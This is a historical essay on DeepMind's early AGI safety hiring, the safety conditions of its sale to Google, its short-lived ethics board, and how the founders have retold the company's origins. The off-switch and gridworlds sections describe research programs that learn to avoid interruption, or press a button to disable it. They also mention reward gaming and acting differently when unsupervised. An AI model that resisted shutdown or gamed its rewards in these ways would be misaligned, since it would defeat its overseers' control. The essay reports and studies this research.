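Applicants heard more in person, in the conversations about AGI and its risks that Legg described to TIME in 2023. These were an easy way to find recruits who took AGI seriously, but an applicant could pass by being excited about AGI rather than worried about it. Legg's account is also weaker evidence because he gave it years after the events.

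### The first safety researchers

Legg gave his fullest account of early safety hiring on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023. He said it had always been hard to hire people to work on AGI safety, and that DeepMind made its first such hire "in 2013 or so". That researcher had already published on AGI safety, but even he agreed to work on it only part-time, because giving up all other research might have damaged his career.

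In the same answer, Legg said that DeepMind had "always had an AGI safety group". Unless he was counting himself as the group, this is hard to reconcile with his statement that the company went about three years without hiring anyone for safety, and then hired one person for part of the week. The statement about hiring is probably more reliable, because Legg had no reason to make the early effort sound smaller than it was.

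He didn't name the researcher. Orseau partly fits the description. He had co-written a 2011 paper on how learning agents might tamper with their rewards, and dblp, a database of computer science papers, lists ordinary machine-learning work by him in 2015. But he may have joined later, and other people could fit equally well.

More safety researchers joined DeepMind in 2016. That November, Business Insider's *DeepMind has hired AI safety experts to protect us from dangerous machines* (2016) named three recruits, Viktoriya Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega. Its reporter couldn't find out when the safety group had started, and DeepMind did not immediately reply to a request for comment. Krakovna had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival, with Tallinn and the physicist Max Tegmark. Leike was also an associate of the Future of Humanity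 Institute, Nick Bostrom's research group at Oxford. DeepMind was therefore still recruiting from the small community that had worried about AGI for years, and these recruits were now willing to work mainly on safety.

In January 2017 DeepMind had about 400 employees, according to NZEdge's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*, a digest of a profile of Legg. Legg was responsible for the company's safety work but spent much of his time on hiring and on deciding what DeepMind should work on next. The size of the safety team at that time is not public. The main safety paper of 2017 had eight authors, including Legg and a doctoral student based partly at an Australian university. Eight people would have been 2% of the staff, but the share working on safety could have been somewhat higher or lower, since not every author worked on safety full-time and some safety researchers may not have been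 authors.

Hodson reports that DeepMind spent £200 million on staff in 2017. If safety researchers cost as much as other staff, their 2% share comes to £4 million. This was a lot of money for a field that had barely existed a few years earlier, but a small part of what the company was spending to build AGI.

### The off switch

*Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, was the first of the safety papers to attract wide attention. It is about how people could interrupt a learning program without teaching it to avoid interruptions. Stuart Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and was a research associate of MIRI, the former Singularity Institute, which announced the paper on 1 June 2016 (MIRI, *New paper*, 2016).

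"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains somebody has to switch the robot off and bring it in, so it earns nothing for that trip. Trips outside therefore earn 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner wanted it to carry boxes whenever it could.

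Orseau and Armstrong made two changes to the usual picture. They treated an interruption as a temporary takeover of the robot's behaviour, so that it was not part of the task the robot was learning about. They then looked for learning methods that ignore such takeovers. Two standard methods differ in exactly this respect:

- In Q-learning, the robot judges an action by the best thing it could do next, whatever it actually does. Outdoors, the best next step is to carry in a box, so it values going out at 1 however often someone stops it.
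- In Sarsa, the robot judges an action by what it actually does next. If someone stops it half the time, it values going out at 0.5 and stays indoors.

These figures ignore the slight discount that both methods usually apply to later rewards. Orseau and Armstrong proved that a robot using Q-learning will eventually behave as though nobody would ever interrupt it again, provided the interruptions leave it enough opportunity to explore. They also showed that a simple change to Sarsa gives the same result. They proved that even an idealised agent much like AIXI can be made interruptible, and offered this as a counterexample to the fear that a superintelligent machine would necessarily resist being shut down.

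This was real work on AGI risk, but it covered a narrow part of the problem. Orseau and Armstrong assumed that the robot's owner had already given it the right goal, whereas the institute mainly feared that people would get the goal wrong. In their proof for Q-learning, they also assumed that the robot faces a limited number of situations and visits them again and again. The proof therefore didn't cover DQN, DeepMind's best-known Q-learning program, which used a neural network that had to generalise to screens it had never seen. Mnih and colleagues admitted that DQN came with no theoretical guarantees.

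Orseau told the Future of Humanity Institute that the collaboration was "one of the first steps toward AI Safety research". He may have meant DeepMind's research or the whole field's, but either way he did not think he was continuing a programme that had run since 2010. The two organisations also began holding monthly seminars for their safety researchers.

### Testing for safety

In June 2017, researchers from DeepMind and its rival OpenAI published *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. They included Legg, who had worried in 2011 about a secret race. They taught programs a goal by having people choose which of two short clips showed better behaviour, instead of writing down a reward in advance. This was closer to the institute's worry, because people often recognise what they want but can't specify it exactly. In an accompanying post, *Learning through human feedback*, Leike,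 Martic and Legg (2017) wrote that DeepMind had "a team dedicated to technical AI Safety" and that research in the field should be open and collaborative.

In November 2017, Leike, Martic and colleagues published *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of simple tests set in small worlds of at most ten squares by ten. Each world was designed to show a particular kind of unsafe behaviour. The tests covered eight problems, including reward gaming, harmful side effects, and behaving differently when a supervisor is absent. In each world the program receives a reward, and the researchers keep a second score, hidden from the program, that measures what they actually want.

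In one of these worlds, a program earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses a point for every step. Its direct route passes through a square where there is a 50% chance that someone will stop it. If that happens, it is stuck until the game ends at 100 steps. It can also take a detour to press a button that disables the interruption. Suppose that the direct route takes 7 steps and the detour 11. The program then has these choices:

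| Route | If nobody stops it | If somebody stops it | Average reward | Hidden score when not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 43 | −100 | −28.5 | 43 |
| Press the button first | 39 | Cannot happen | 39 | 39 |

A program that maximises its reward will press the button. The hidden score counts only the games in which nobody stops the program, so it favours a program that takes the direct route and accepts being stopped. Leike and colleagues tested two recent learning programs, one of them an extension of DQN, and found that both did well on the visible reward and badly on the hidden score. They had expected this, since neither program had a way to deal with a goal that was hidden from it.

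Leike and colleagues wrote that they had chosen the problems with AGI in mind. They also called AI safety a "nascent field" and said these long-term problems might be less relevant until powerful general systems existed. Legg, a co-author, had given Kruel a stronger version of this caveat six years earlier, but by 2017 he evidently thought researchers understood enough to begin.

### How DeepMind described its safety work

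For some time the founders said less about this work in public than their researchers did. In January 2017 their review of the year, *DeepMind's work in 2016* (Hassabis, Suleyman and Legg, 2017), covered AlphaGo, speech synthesis, hospital projects and the cooling of Google's data centres, but did not mention the safety team or the off-switch paper. It mentioned safety once, alongside transparency, in a sentence about the Partnership on AI, a group DeepMind had helped found to develop good practice across the industry.

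This omission is more telling than the website's. All three founders signed the review, they had recently hired several safety researchers, and they had plenty of room. But they were writing for a general audience, and a paragraph on machines that refuse to be switched off would have seemed at odds with their statement that DeepMind was still "a long way" from anything people would call intelligence.

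By December, DeepMind had changed its approach. DeepMind (2017) reported in its next review that it had an "established technical safety team" working to keep future systems under "meaningful human control". In October it had also launched DeepMind Ethics & Society, a unit it planned to expand to 25 people within a year, according to IBTimes UK. The unit's leaders described their subject as the ethical and social impact of AI, so most of this growth would not have gone into work on AGI risk. At 25 people, the unit would have had about three times as many members as the gridworlds paper had authors.

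DeepMind's technical safety work also grew. By the end of 2019, Leike was leading one of three teams in its technical AGI group, all working to make advanced AI safe and beneficial, according to the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019).

### Why there was so little before 2016

Secrecy explains some of the gap. TheJournal.ie's *Google steps up AI efforts with $500 million purchase of DeepMind* reported that DeepMind was still in "stealth mode" when Google bought it. An undated LessWrong comment, *Create a Direct Friendly AGI Investment Vehicle*, shows how little even an interested outsider could learn. The commenter wanted to invest in safe AGI, thought DeepMind seemed to be starting with AI for social games, and could only guess whether the founders had discussed safety with Thiel.

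The company also had a reason to be quiet after it became famous. According to Hodson, it wanted to avoid scaring the public with the prospect of AGI, and its researchers needed several layers of internal approval before submitting a paper. A paper on how an AGI might go wrong could have been especially hard to get approved, though Hodson was describing complaints from around 2019. But Legg's own account of one part-time researcher in about 2013 suggests that the company had little safety work to keep secret at that time.

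In DeepMind's first two or three years, the founders had little money, no product, and a program that was losing at *Pong*. The company's small size explains that period fairly well, but not 2014 and 2015, when Google was funding it.

Legg's difficulty in hiring is a better explanation for that period. A researcher who switched to AGI safety in 2013 was taking a professional risk. Even in 2018, when the subject was more respectable, Leike said in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) that the team most lacked people with doctorates in machine learning or equivalent experience. But DeepMind had persuaded hundreds of talented people to work on building AGI, an unfashionable goal that could also once have ruined a career. It could presumably have found a few more for safety if the founders had cared about it as much.

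Legg's chicken-and-egg argument fits part of the record. It implies, roughly, that safety experiments would begin once suitable systems existed. The gridworlds experiments used programs descended from DeepMind's earlier successes, and nobody could have run them in 2010.

It doesn't fit the off-switch paper nearly as well. Q-learning dates from around 1990, and Hutter had published the theory behind the idealised agent by 2005. Orseau and Armstrong used a few later ideas, but somebody could have done most of the work when DeepMind was founded. It was the sort of theoretical question that Legg had said people could usefully study in advance, and his doctorate on AIXI made him one of the few people well prepared to study it. Legg himself had a good excuse, because he was busy helping to run a company. But the founders also decided what everyone else there would work on, and for several years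 they put almost all of that effort into making their programs more capable.

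## The safety terms of the 2014 sale to Google

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, after Hassabis had spent much of the previous year negotiating the terms. Before that, the founders had given up very little for the sake of safety, and the company carried on whether or not they warned recruits about AGI. Once negotiations began, every condition they asked for could lower the price or end the talks.

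### Why they sold

Hassabis had always told his employees that DeepMind would stay independent. According to Metz and colleagues, he believed this was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. He changed his mind in late 2012, after DeepMind lost the auction for Hinton's company to Google. Companies as rich as Google could presumably hire away his staff too, and he decided he had no choice but to sell.

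Money was a worry too. Thiel had stopped investing by then, and according to Mallaby's biography, funding was adequate in 2010 but became uncomfortably tight, and Hassabis disliked spending his time raising it. Hodson disagrees, writing that DeepMind had plenty of cash and that Hassabis didn't need to sell. Both could be right if the company could pay its salaries but couldn't afford the computers it would eventually need. In Mallaby's account, Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), an article based on the biography, credits him with knowing when he sold that the AI race would go to whoever could afford to stay in it. That may be true, but it is easy to credit someone with such foresight after the fact.

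The disagreement affects how strongly the safety terms show the founders' concern about AGI safety. The terms were unusual for the sale of a technology company, so insisting on them was a real risk if the founders had to sell, whereas if DeepMind could have carried on alone, they could make these demands and walk away if refused.

### The offers

Google and Facebook were both trying to buy DeepMind by the end of 2012. Metz and colleagues report that Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered the founders more money but would not agree to their conditions. Fortune also reported in 2026 that Hassabis had turned down a higher offer from Facebook (now Meta). Tallinn, who said he had not been privy to the details of the negotiations, told The Guardian in January 2017 that Google's offer hadn't been the best "in pure financial terms" and that DeepMind accepted it partly because Google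 promised an ethics board.

This looks like the best evidence that the founders would give something up for safety, but they had other reasons to refuse Facebook. Mallaby writes that a conversation with Zuckerberg convinced Hassabis that Zuckerberg didn't see why AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Someone who wanted to build AGI would avoid a half-interested owner even if that owner agreed to every safety clause. Google also had the computing power. The founders may well have insisted on the safety conditions and still chosen Google mostly for other reasons.

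Musk and Luke Nosek, another PayPal co-founder, also tried to put together a rival bid. R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026) dates the attempt to late 2013, while Mallaby puts it in early 2014. Musk and Nosek called Hassabis from a closet at a party in Los Angeles and talked to him for an hour. Musk argued that Larry Page, Google's co-founder and its chief executive at the time, should not control AI's future.

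Hassabis turned down Musk, the bidder most openly afraid of AGI, but the refusal is weak evidence of how much Hassabis valued safety. Although a founder who cared only about safety had some reason to prefer Musk, being afraid of AGI doesn't make someone a careful owner of it. It was also doubtful whether Musk could raise enough money without Thiel, and accounts conflict on whether Musk or Google offered DeepMind more autonomy. The refusal does fit Mallaby's view that computing power came first.

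Reports of the price differ. On the day of the sale, The Information, a technology news site, put it at more than $500 million. Hodson gives $600 million, while Metz and colleagues and the Berggruen Institute's short biography *Mustafa Suleyman* give $650 million. The Guardian gives £400 million, or about $660 million at the exchange rate of the time.

The size of Facebook's offer would be a more useful number, but nobody has published it. Hodson estimates that Hassabis's shares were worth around £100 million. If Facebook had offered a fifth more, Hassabis would have given up about £20 million by choosing Google and would still have become very rich. That would have been a real sacrifice, though an easier one if, as Hodson believes, he cares about money only as a means to his life's work.

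### What Google agreed to

Neither company has published the terms of the sale. Journalists have described four:

1. **A bar on military use.** Metz and colleagues write that the founders insisted that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. Press coverage a little over a year after the sale had already mentioned the bar, and extended it to intelligence work.
2. **Separate operation.** Hodson reports that DeepMind would run as a separate entity, with access to Google's money and computers.
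3. **Protection for its intellectual property.** Google could not take control of it unilaterally, according to Hodson.
4. **An ethics board with control over AGI.** Hodson's source, a person familiar with the transaction, described a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. Senior barristers in London drew it up, and both companies signed it in the year before the sale. It put DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might exist, under the control of a panel called the Ethics Board.

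The ethics board was the first of these terms to become public, and only through a leak. The Information reported it, citing two people familiar with the deal, and called the step unusual. Google had bought seven robotics companies the previous December, one of them with US military contracts. In *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, Lin and Selinger (2014) wondered whether it had bought DeepMind for the same purpose and was building a robot army. They also asked what DeepMind could be so worried about, and whether the board was a basic precaution or a last-ditch attempt to save humanity from extinction.

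It is fairly certain that some such board was a condition of the sale, because The Information, the *Times* reporters and Tallinn all describe one. The Review Agreement's name, date and legal force are less certain, because they rest on one anonymous source speaking five years later. That person told Hodson that the board was more than cosmetic and gave DeepMind solid legal backing to keep control of its most dangerous technology.

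The published details leave out most of what a lawyer would want to know. For example, nobody has reported who would decide whether a program counts as AGI. Legg had predicted in 2009 that when AGI arrived, sceptics would deny it, and Google would have had a strong commercial reason to side with them. It is also unreported who appointed the ethics board's members, how they would vote or whether they could stop DeepMind itself from doing something dangerous.

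It is also unclear how the safety terms could have been enforced. After the sale, Google was DeepMind's only shareholder, and a sole shareholder can normally replace a company's directors. Unless the founders or an outside party had also signed the contract, Google might have controlled both sides of it.

It is unclear which founder wanted which term. Metz and colleagues attribute both conditions to the three of them together. In Mallaby's biography, Suleyman is the most eager to push Google into accepting an ethics and safety board. In April 2025, TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* credited Hassabis with extracting the military pledge. None of these accounts gives Legg a demand of his own, which is odd because his fear of AGI is the best documented of the three. He may have left the negotiating to the other two, or journalists may have heard less from him.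 If Suleyman was the main force behind the board, it may have owed as much to his concern about misuse and concentrated power as to Legg's concern about superintelligence.

### The board's one meeting

The ethics board first met on 14 August 2015, more than eighteen months after the sale, in a conference room next to Musk's office at SpaceX. Metz and colleagues, who spoke to three people familiar with the meeting, report that those present included Page and two other Google executives, Sergey Brin and Eric Schmidt. Musk also attended, as did Reid Hoffman, the investor who later interviewed Suleyman for Greylock, and Toby Ord, an Australian philosopher who studies threats to human survival.

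The founders told the board they were pressing ahead and knew the technology carried serious risks. Suleyman then gave a talk called "The Pitchforkers Are Coming". He warned of an explosion in disinformation and said people who lost their jobs to AI would blame Google. He thought the company would need to share its wealth and help provide a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Musk agreed. Schmidt said the worries were completely overblown, and Page thought AI would create more jobs than it destroyed.

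The board meant to oversee AGI met only once, and the only argument reported from that meeting was about jobs. This was a serious social issue, but a separate one from whether people could keep control of a superintelligent machine. The founders may have discussed control too, since reporters give only a few details of the meeting.

The board never met again. One difficulty was that Google's leaders sat on a board meant to restrain Google, and they did not share the founders' worries. A few weeks earlier, at Musk's birthday party, Page had argued that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. When Musk said this would be the end of humanity, Page called him a "specieist", someone who unfairly favours humans over digital life. The founders may have chosen Google for safety's sake, but its chief executive seemed fairly relaxed about machines replacing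 people, though the founders may not have known this in 2013.

Within months, the outside members Musk and Hoffman were backing a new rival laboratory, OpenAI. Mallaby writes that Hassabis had invited them in good faith, and was angry that they had listened to DeepMind's plans and then used what they heard against him. After that, he had good reason to be wary of outsiders. A board needs members who understand the technology and don't depend on the company, but the rich and well-informed people who fitted that description were also best placed to start a competitor.

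In January 2016 Hassabis told The Guardian that the board had convened and was "progressing very well", and that its purpose at that stage was mostly to educate its members. This description was generous, since the board's only meeting had been five months earlier, though he may still have expected a second. DeepMind continued to refuse to name the members. When it set up its ethics research unit in October 2017, Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society* (2017) pointed out that the unit was not the board Google had promised.

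Nick Bostrom defended the delay, telling The Guardian that since the board was meant for long-term issues, it was probably more important to do it well than quickly. That was a reasonable view when no AGI existed. A panel can also keep its legal powers without meeting, which may be how Hodson's sources could still describe the board as a working safeguard in 2019. But the members needed to know what DeepMind was doing, and to trust each other, long before they had to make an urgent decision.

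### Trying to leave Google

From 2015 the founders also sought to make DeepMind a semi-independent company, in talks known as Project Mario. They wanted a board of nine, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three from outside. Hoffman pledged $1 billion.

A majority would take five of the nine votes, so DeepMind's three members, voting together, would need two of the three outsiders to win, as would Alphabet's three. The outsiders would therefore decide any dispute between the two companies, and the outcome would depend on who chose them. The founders would have had to accept that Alphabet and the outsiders could outvote them six to three. But Google already owned the whole company, so even three votes out of nine would have increased the founders' formal power.

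Hoffman's $1 billion pledge would have covered less than three years of losses at DeepMind's 2017 rate. Hodson reports that DeepMind lost £282 million that year, or roughly $365 million. DeepMind also earned £54 million that year from work for other Alphabet companies, income it might have lost by leaving.

Metz and colleagues write that by 2017 the founders were increasingly worried about what Google would do with their inventions, and tried to break away. Google responded by giving them and their staff higher salaries and more stock, and they stayed. The founders had to stay until a certain date to keep everything they had made from the sale, and a source close to the company told Hodson that Alphabet had pushed this date back by two years.

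Meanwhile, DeepMind was losing control of other parts of its work. In November 2018 Google announced that it was absorbing the health division, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals only three days' notice. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patient data would never be linked with Google accounts or services. DeepMind said that its contracts had not moved to Google and would move only with the hospitals' consent.

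In late April 2021, DeepMind told its staff that Google had called off the talks over its independence, according to Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report. Senior managers had spent years asking for an independent legal structure for their more sensitive research. Singh (2021) writes in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* that the options included a partial spin-out and a legal form that nonprofit groups use. DeepMind got neither, and an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review its work instead. In the sale, the founders had asked for an independent board of technologists and ethicists.

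Little of DeepMind's separate operation remains either. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in April 2023. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as an attempt to avoid falling behind in the AI race. Hassabis ran the merged laboratory from London for three years. When he handed over to Kavukcuoglu in August 2026, Google did not appoint another chief executive of DeepMind. Kavukcuoglu works in California and reports directly to Sundar Pichai, the head of Google and Alphabet, according to Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026).

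### What became of the military bar

The military ban was the simplest of the terms, because it is usually clear whether a customer is an army, while people can disagree about whether a program is an AGI. The ban also applied from the first day, while the AGI clause might not matter for decades.

By April 2025 the pledge was "no more", according to TIME, and Google was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to the American and Israeli militaries. In 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary from that year, points out that Hassabis had sold DeepMind on condition that something like this would not happen, and calls it "a cautionary tale". It also covers the resignation of Alex Turner, a researcher who had tried to prevent the agreement. *Why I Left Google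 DeepMind*, a first-hand account of trying to prevent such an agreement, describes how the Pentagon pressed AI companies to accept deals without restrictions on killer robots or mass surveillance. Its author wanted AI ethics commitments "to hold under pressure".

Nobody has explained how the ban ended. If it was in the contract, someone at DeepMind may have agreed to drop it, or Google may have ignored it without being taken to court. It may also have been only an informal promise. According to TBPN Digest, Mallaby accepts that Hassabis has "slipped" on the commitment, which suggests that Hassabis gave way to some extent.

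### Safety or independence

The terms support two readings of what the founders wanted. They may have feared what AGI might do and used the only real bargaining power they would ever have to put limits on it. Or they may have wanted to keep running their own company, and safety was their best argument because a buyer would find it more awkward to refuse them control if they said humanity might depend on it.

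The timing favours the first reading. In 2013 a safety clause brought no public credit, and the founders did not seek any, since news of the board came from a leak. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which made AGI risk much better known, did not appear until the summer after the sale. In *General Purpose Learning Machines* (2015), Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman wrote that they had been "standing up for the idea" that AI safety and ethics deserved serious thought. If they had, they did so mostly in private. People who had invented a concern for safety to improve their reputation would probably have announced it.

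That argument doesn't count against the second reading, because safety could have helped them in the negotiations without any publicity. Metz and colleagues' account of what Hassabis told his employees also makes the two motives hard to separate. If he thought independence kept the technology safe, he would have asked for much the same terms whichever he cared about more.

The scope of the terms is some evidence that the founders wanted more than independence. Founders who wanted only to be left alone would have asked for control of their budget, hiring and research. A panel on AGI, which might be decades away, would have done little for them in the meantime. The ban on military use didn't make them more independent either, and it closed off a source of income. But Hassabis had wanted to build AGI for most of his life, so he had a personal reason to keep control of it even if he thought it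 perfectly safe.

A better test is whether the founders were willing to be overruled themselves. Fear of AGI is a reason to want a check on everyone who might build it, including oneself, but a desire for independence is only a reason to want a check on Google. The evidence on this is mixed:

- A source close to both companies told Hodson that all three founders sat on the Ethics Board. If they had a majority or a veto, the board protected them from Google and did nothing to protect anyone from them.
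- At the SpaceX meeting they had to answer to people who disagreed with them, among them Google's leaders and Musk.
- Under Project Mario they would have accepted six votes out of nine that were not their own.
- Mike Bracken, a member of the outside panel for DeepMind's health division, quit in December 2017 because he thought it was more about window-dressing than oversight. According to people familiar with the event, Suleyman scoffed when Bracken asked for the powers of a non-executive director. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this, and the panel's chair defended its independence.

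Bracken's panel had nothing to do with AGI, and Suleyman was only one of the three founders, but the episode suggests that a founder who demanded a strong board over Google could be less keen on one over himself. The text of the Review Agreement would be better evidence than any of this. A clause that let outsiders stop DeepMind's own research would strongly support the safety reading. If the contract only kept Google out, it would look much more like a bid for independence. The terms of Facebook's offer would also help, particularly if the founders had refused full autonomy without an ethics board.

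From what is known, both motives were probably present, and the safety terms were more than a pretext. It would have been strange for a founder who thought AGI was harmless to ask for several of them.

The later failures are weaker evidence about the founders' motives than they seem. The board met once, and Google now works with the military, so the founders could not enforce the terms they had won, but they may still have meant them. Their decision to stay in 2017 is also ambiguous. A founder who was terrified of AGI might have stayed because leaving would have put the technology entirely in Page's hands, and one who mainly wanted to build it might have stayed for the computers. If Hassabis did give up the military ban willingly, that would mainly be evidence of his priorities in the 2020s, when he had thousands of colleagues and several fast rivals to think about.

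Even the sale is evidence of the founders' concerns in 2013, three years after they started DeepMind. Some of the terms dealt with problems they didn't have in 2010, when they had no parent company and their program couldn't win a point at *Pong*. Their fear of AGI may have predated the negotiations with Google, but some of their demands could have come from a newer fear of Google itself.

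## How the founding has been retold since 2014

After the sale to Google made DeepMind well known, people began asking its founders why they had started it, and the answers have varied with the year and the listener. In *The control key* (2023), a magazine article about Musk, Hassabis recalls warning Musk in 2012 about superintelligent machines. Hassabis gave his biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, a more mystical motive. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis* quotes Hassabis as saying that the "true reason" to build AI was to draw closer to "what might be called God".

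Between 2015 and 2026 the founders and their company made these statements about how DeepMind began or what had worried them early on:

| Date | Speaker | What they said | Safety as a founding aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | All three founders, in *General Purpose Learning Machines* | They had been "standing up for the idea" that AI safety and ethics deserved serious thought | A cause they supported |
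| March 2019 | DeepMind, replying to Hodson | Ethics oversight had been a priority "from the earliest days" | An early priority, under the name of ethics |
| 2022 | Suleyman, to Hoffman | After the disappointing climate talks, he looked for a technology that could work on a large scale | Not part of the motive he gave |
| 2023 | Suleyman, to 80,000 Hours | He had always felt like "the weirdo in the corner" urging caution | His own caution, mostly about misuse |
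| September 2023 | Hassabis, in *The control key* | He told Musk in 2012 to count AI among the threats to humanity | A concern he voiced two years after the founding |
| October 2023 | Legg, on the Dwarkesh Podcast | He had worried about AGI safety "well before DeepMind" | His own concern, older than the company |
| March 2026 | Hassabis, to Mallaby | He wanted to draw closer to the intelligence that may have designed everything | Not the "true reason" |
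| June 2026 | Hassabis, at Stanford | He wanted "the ultimate tool for science" | Absent from his account of the original plan |

No founder says in these statements that he started DeepMind because he was afraid of AGI. The 2015 and 2019 statements are collective and mild. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Legg and Suleyman described their own early worries much more plainly. By 2026, Hassabis had instead come to attribute the company's founding to his love of science.

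If the founders had been rewriting their past to look responsible, Hassabis would have had the most to gain, because he was running the laboratory and calling for regulation. Yet he gives curiosity as his reason. That motive is also flattering, especially for a Nobel laureate, so his answer isn't free of self-interest either.

The founders' accounts have changed partly because interviewers ask different questions. Legg mentioned his early worry because the interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast had asked whether DeepMind had done more for safety or for capabilities, which few interviewers would have thought to ask in 2015. How often the founders bring up safety therefore partly reflects how interested other people have become in it.

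### Checking the memories

Legg wrote so much before 2010 that his memories can be compared with the record. They are fairly accurate, though they have changed somewhat over time.

Shane Legg told TIME in 2023 that more than twenty years earlier he had predicted a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. But in a December 2009 blog post, he wrote that he had spent ten years predicting 2025 and that his average estimate of 2028 was new. He seems to have merged the two forecasts, though the three-year difference hardly matters.

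His reasons have moved further. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he explained that he formed his view around 2001, after reading Kurzweil, and gave this argument:

1. Computing power and the amount of data in the world would both grow exponentially for decades.
2. An algorithm that could make use of ever more computing power and data would therefore become more and more valuable, so researchers would probably find one.
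3. Better algorithms would in turn make computing power and data more valuable, which would attract more investment in all three.
4. During the 2020s it would become possible to train a model on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and big things would start to happen.

This is close to what happened with language models. In 2009 he argued mostly from supercomputers and neuroscience, and he thought the hard part would be finding something to do the job of the brain's cortex. He may have already had the argument about data in mind and left it out of the post. Or, knowing what worked, he may now remember best the part of his old reasoning that came true, as honest people commonly do.

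Shane Legg's view of what machines could become has barely changed. In *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), an interview on Google DeepMind's own podcast, he compared a 20-watt brain with a 200-megawatt data centre, which uses ten million times as much power. Signals in a data centre can also travel about ten million times as fast as signals in the brain. His thesis had made the same kind of comparison seventeen years earlier, with slightly different numbers.

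Legg says his concern for safety began earlier than the documents show. In *System Two Safety*, a December talk, Legg (2023) said he had been thinking about AGI safety for "20 years or something". That would mean since about 2003, when he started his doctorate, five years before the warning in his thesis. He also told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had known Dario Amodei since "2005 or something" and that they had talked on and off about AGI safety. Amodei could presumably confirm this, but a dated email from those years would be better evidence than either man's memory.

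Legg's fear seems, if anything, to have softened. Around 2008 or 2009 he was "not expecting much" from his own contribution to safety, because the problem was so tricky. In 2023 he told TIME there was a 70% chance that he and others would have solved it by 2028. He argued that later research had dealt with many of the difficulties that early researchers foresaw, such as getting machines to understand human values, and that many pessimists had failed to update their views. By the end of 2025 his main interest was what society should do if AGI arrives and is reasonably safe. Hindsight tends to pull memories towards present views, but Legg's old documents are gloomier than his recent interviews, so hindsight is unlikely to have created his early worry.

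There is much less to check Hassabis's memories against. His talk at the 2010 summit and the interview before it were about brains and algorithms, which at least fits the scientific motive he gives now. His warning to Musk has a named source, because *The control key* quotes Hassabis directly on the visit to SpaceX. It came out about two months before the *Times* article, whose reporters didn't say who had told them about the lunch. The accounts differ slightly on the dangers Musk planned to escape. The *Times* mentions overpopulation among others, while *The control key* lists world war, an asteroid strike and the collapse of civilisation. In both, Hassabis raises the danger of AI, but both accounts of this may have come from him, so their agreement doesn't confirm it.

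### Hodson and the question of control

Hodson published his article in March 2019, a few months after Google announced that it was absorbing DeepMind's health division. He tells the founding as a story of ambition. He portrays Hassabis as someone who treats life as a game, collects the skills he needs, finds the money, and then sells the company while keeping the part that matters.

Hodson thinks the contract with Google was only one of the ways Hassabis kept control. Another was the loyalty of researchers, who might otherwise have gone to Facebook or Apple. A third was publicity, which had to be constantly renewed but showed Google that DeepMind was good for its reputation. Hodson ends the article by imagining Hassabis creating AGI "right under Google's nose but beyond its control".

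Hodson acknowledges the danger, writing that nobody knows whether an AGI would be altruistic or vicious, or whether it would submit to human control. But he immediately goes on to ask who should control it if it did. He describes Legg only as "an AGI-obsessed New Zealander" and doesn't mention Legg's thesis or his estimates of the chance of extinction. These are the best evidence that any founder was afraid, and without them the story naturally looks like a struggle over ownership.

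The choice of sources had a similar effect. Without Hassabis as a source, Hodson relied on people such as current and former employees and investors. They could describe contracts, morale and the difficulty of getting a paper approved, but few of them can have been present when the three founders were planning the company in 2010. The article is therefore much stronger on DeepMind's relations with Google than on why the founders started it.

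The account's central claim, that the Review Agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing, is harder to weigh because the source is anonymous and outsiders can't judge the source's motives. The source may have known the contract well, been an ally of the founders who hoped to remind Google publicly of its promises, or both. The description of the contract could be accurate even if the source was an ally.

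Futurism repeated the claim in a summary of the article, writing that the safeguards Hassabis "put in place" could keep AGI in the hands of his own team. Someone who reads both pieces might mistake them for two independent sources. Futurism also changed the wording slightly, presenting an agreement that both companies signed as something Hassabis set up.

### Mallaby's thirty hours

Mallaby says that concern for safety was part of DeepMind from before its founding. Unlike Hodson, he had Hassabis's cooperation, and the two talked for more than thirty hours over about three years. The Wire, an Indian news site, reports that Mallaby also spoke to more than a hundred people, including Suleyman and David Silver, who designed AlphaGo. Penguin, the book's British publisher, advertises "hundreds of hours" of interviews, including some with Hassabis's inner circle, detractors and rivals.

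This much access helps in studying motives because only Hassabis knows what he was thinking in 2010. The book gives his reasons for wanting AGI in far more detail than any earlier account. According to TianPan.co (2026), Hassabis believes that information is more fundamental than matter or energy, so a powerful enough information-processing machine is the most direct way to find out what the universe is. He wants to use AGI much as a physicist uses a particle accelerator. That is a sufficient reason to start the company, even without any concern about AGI's dangers.

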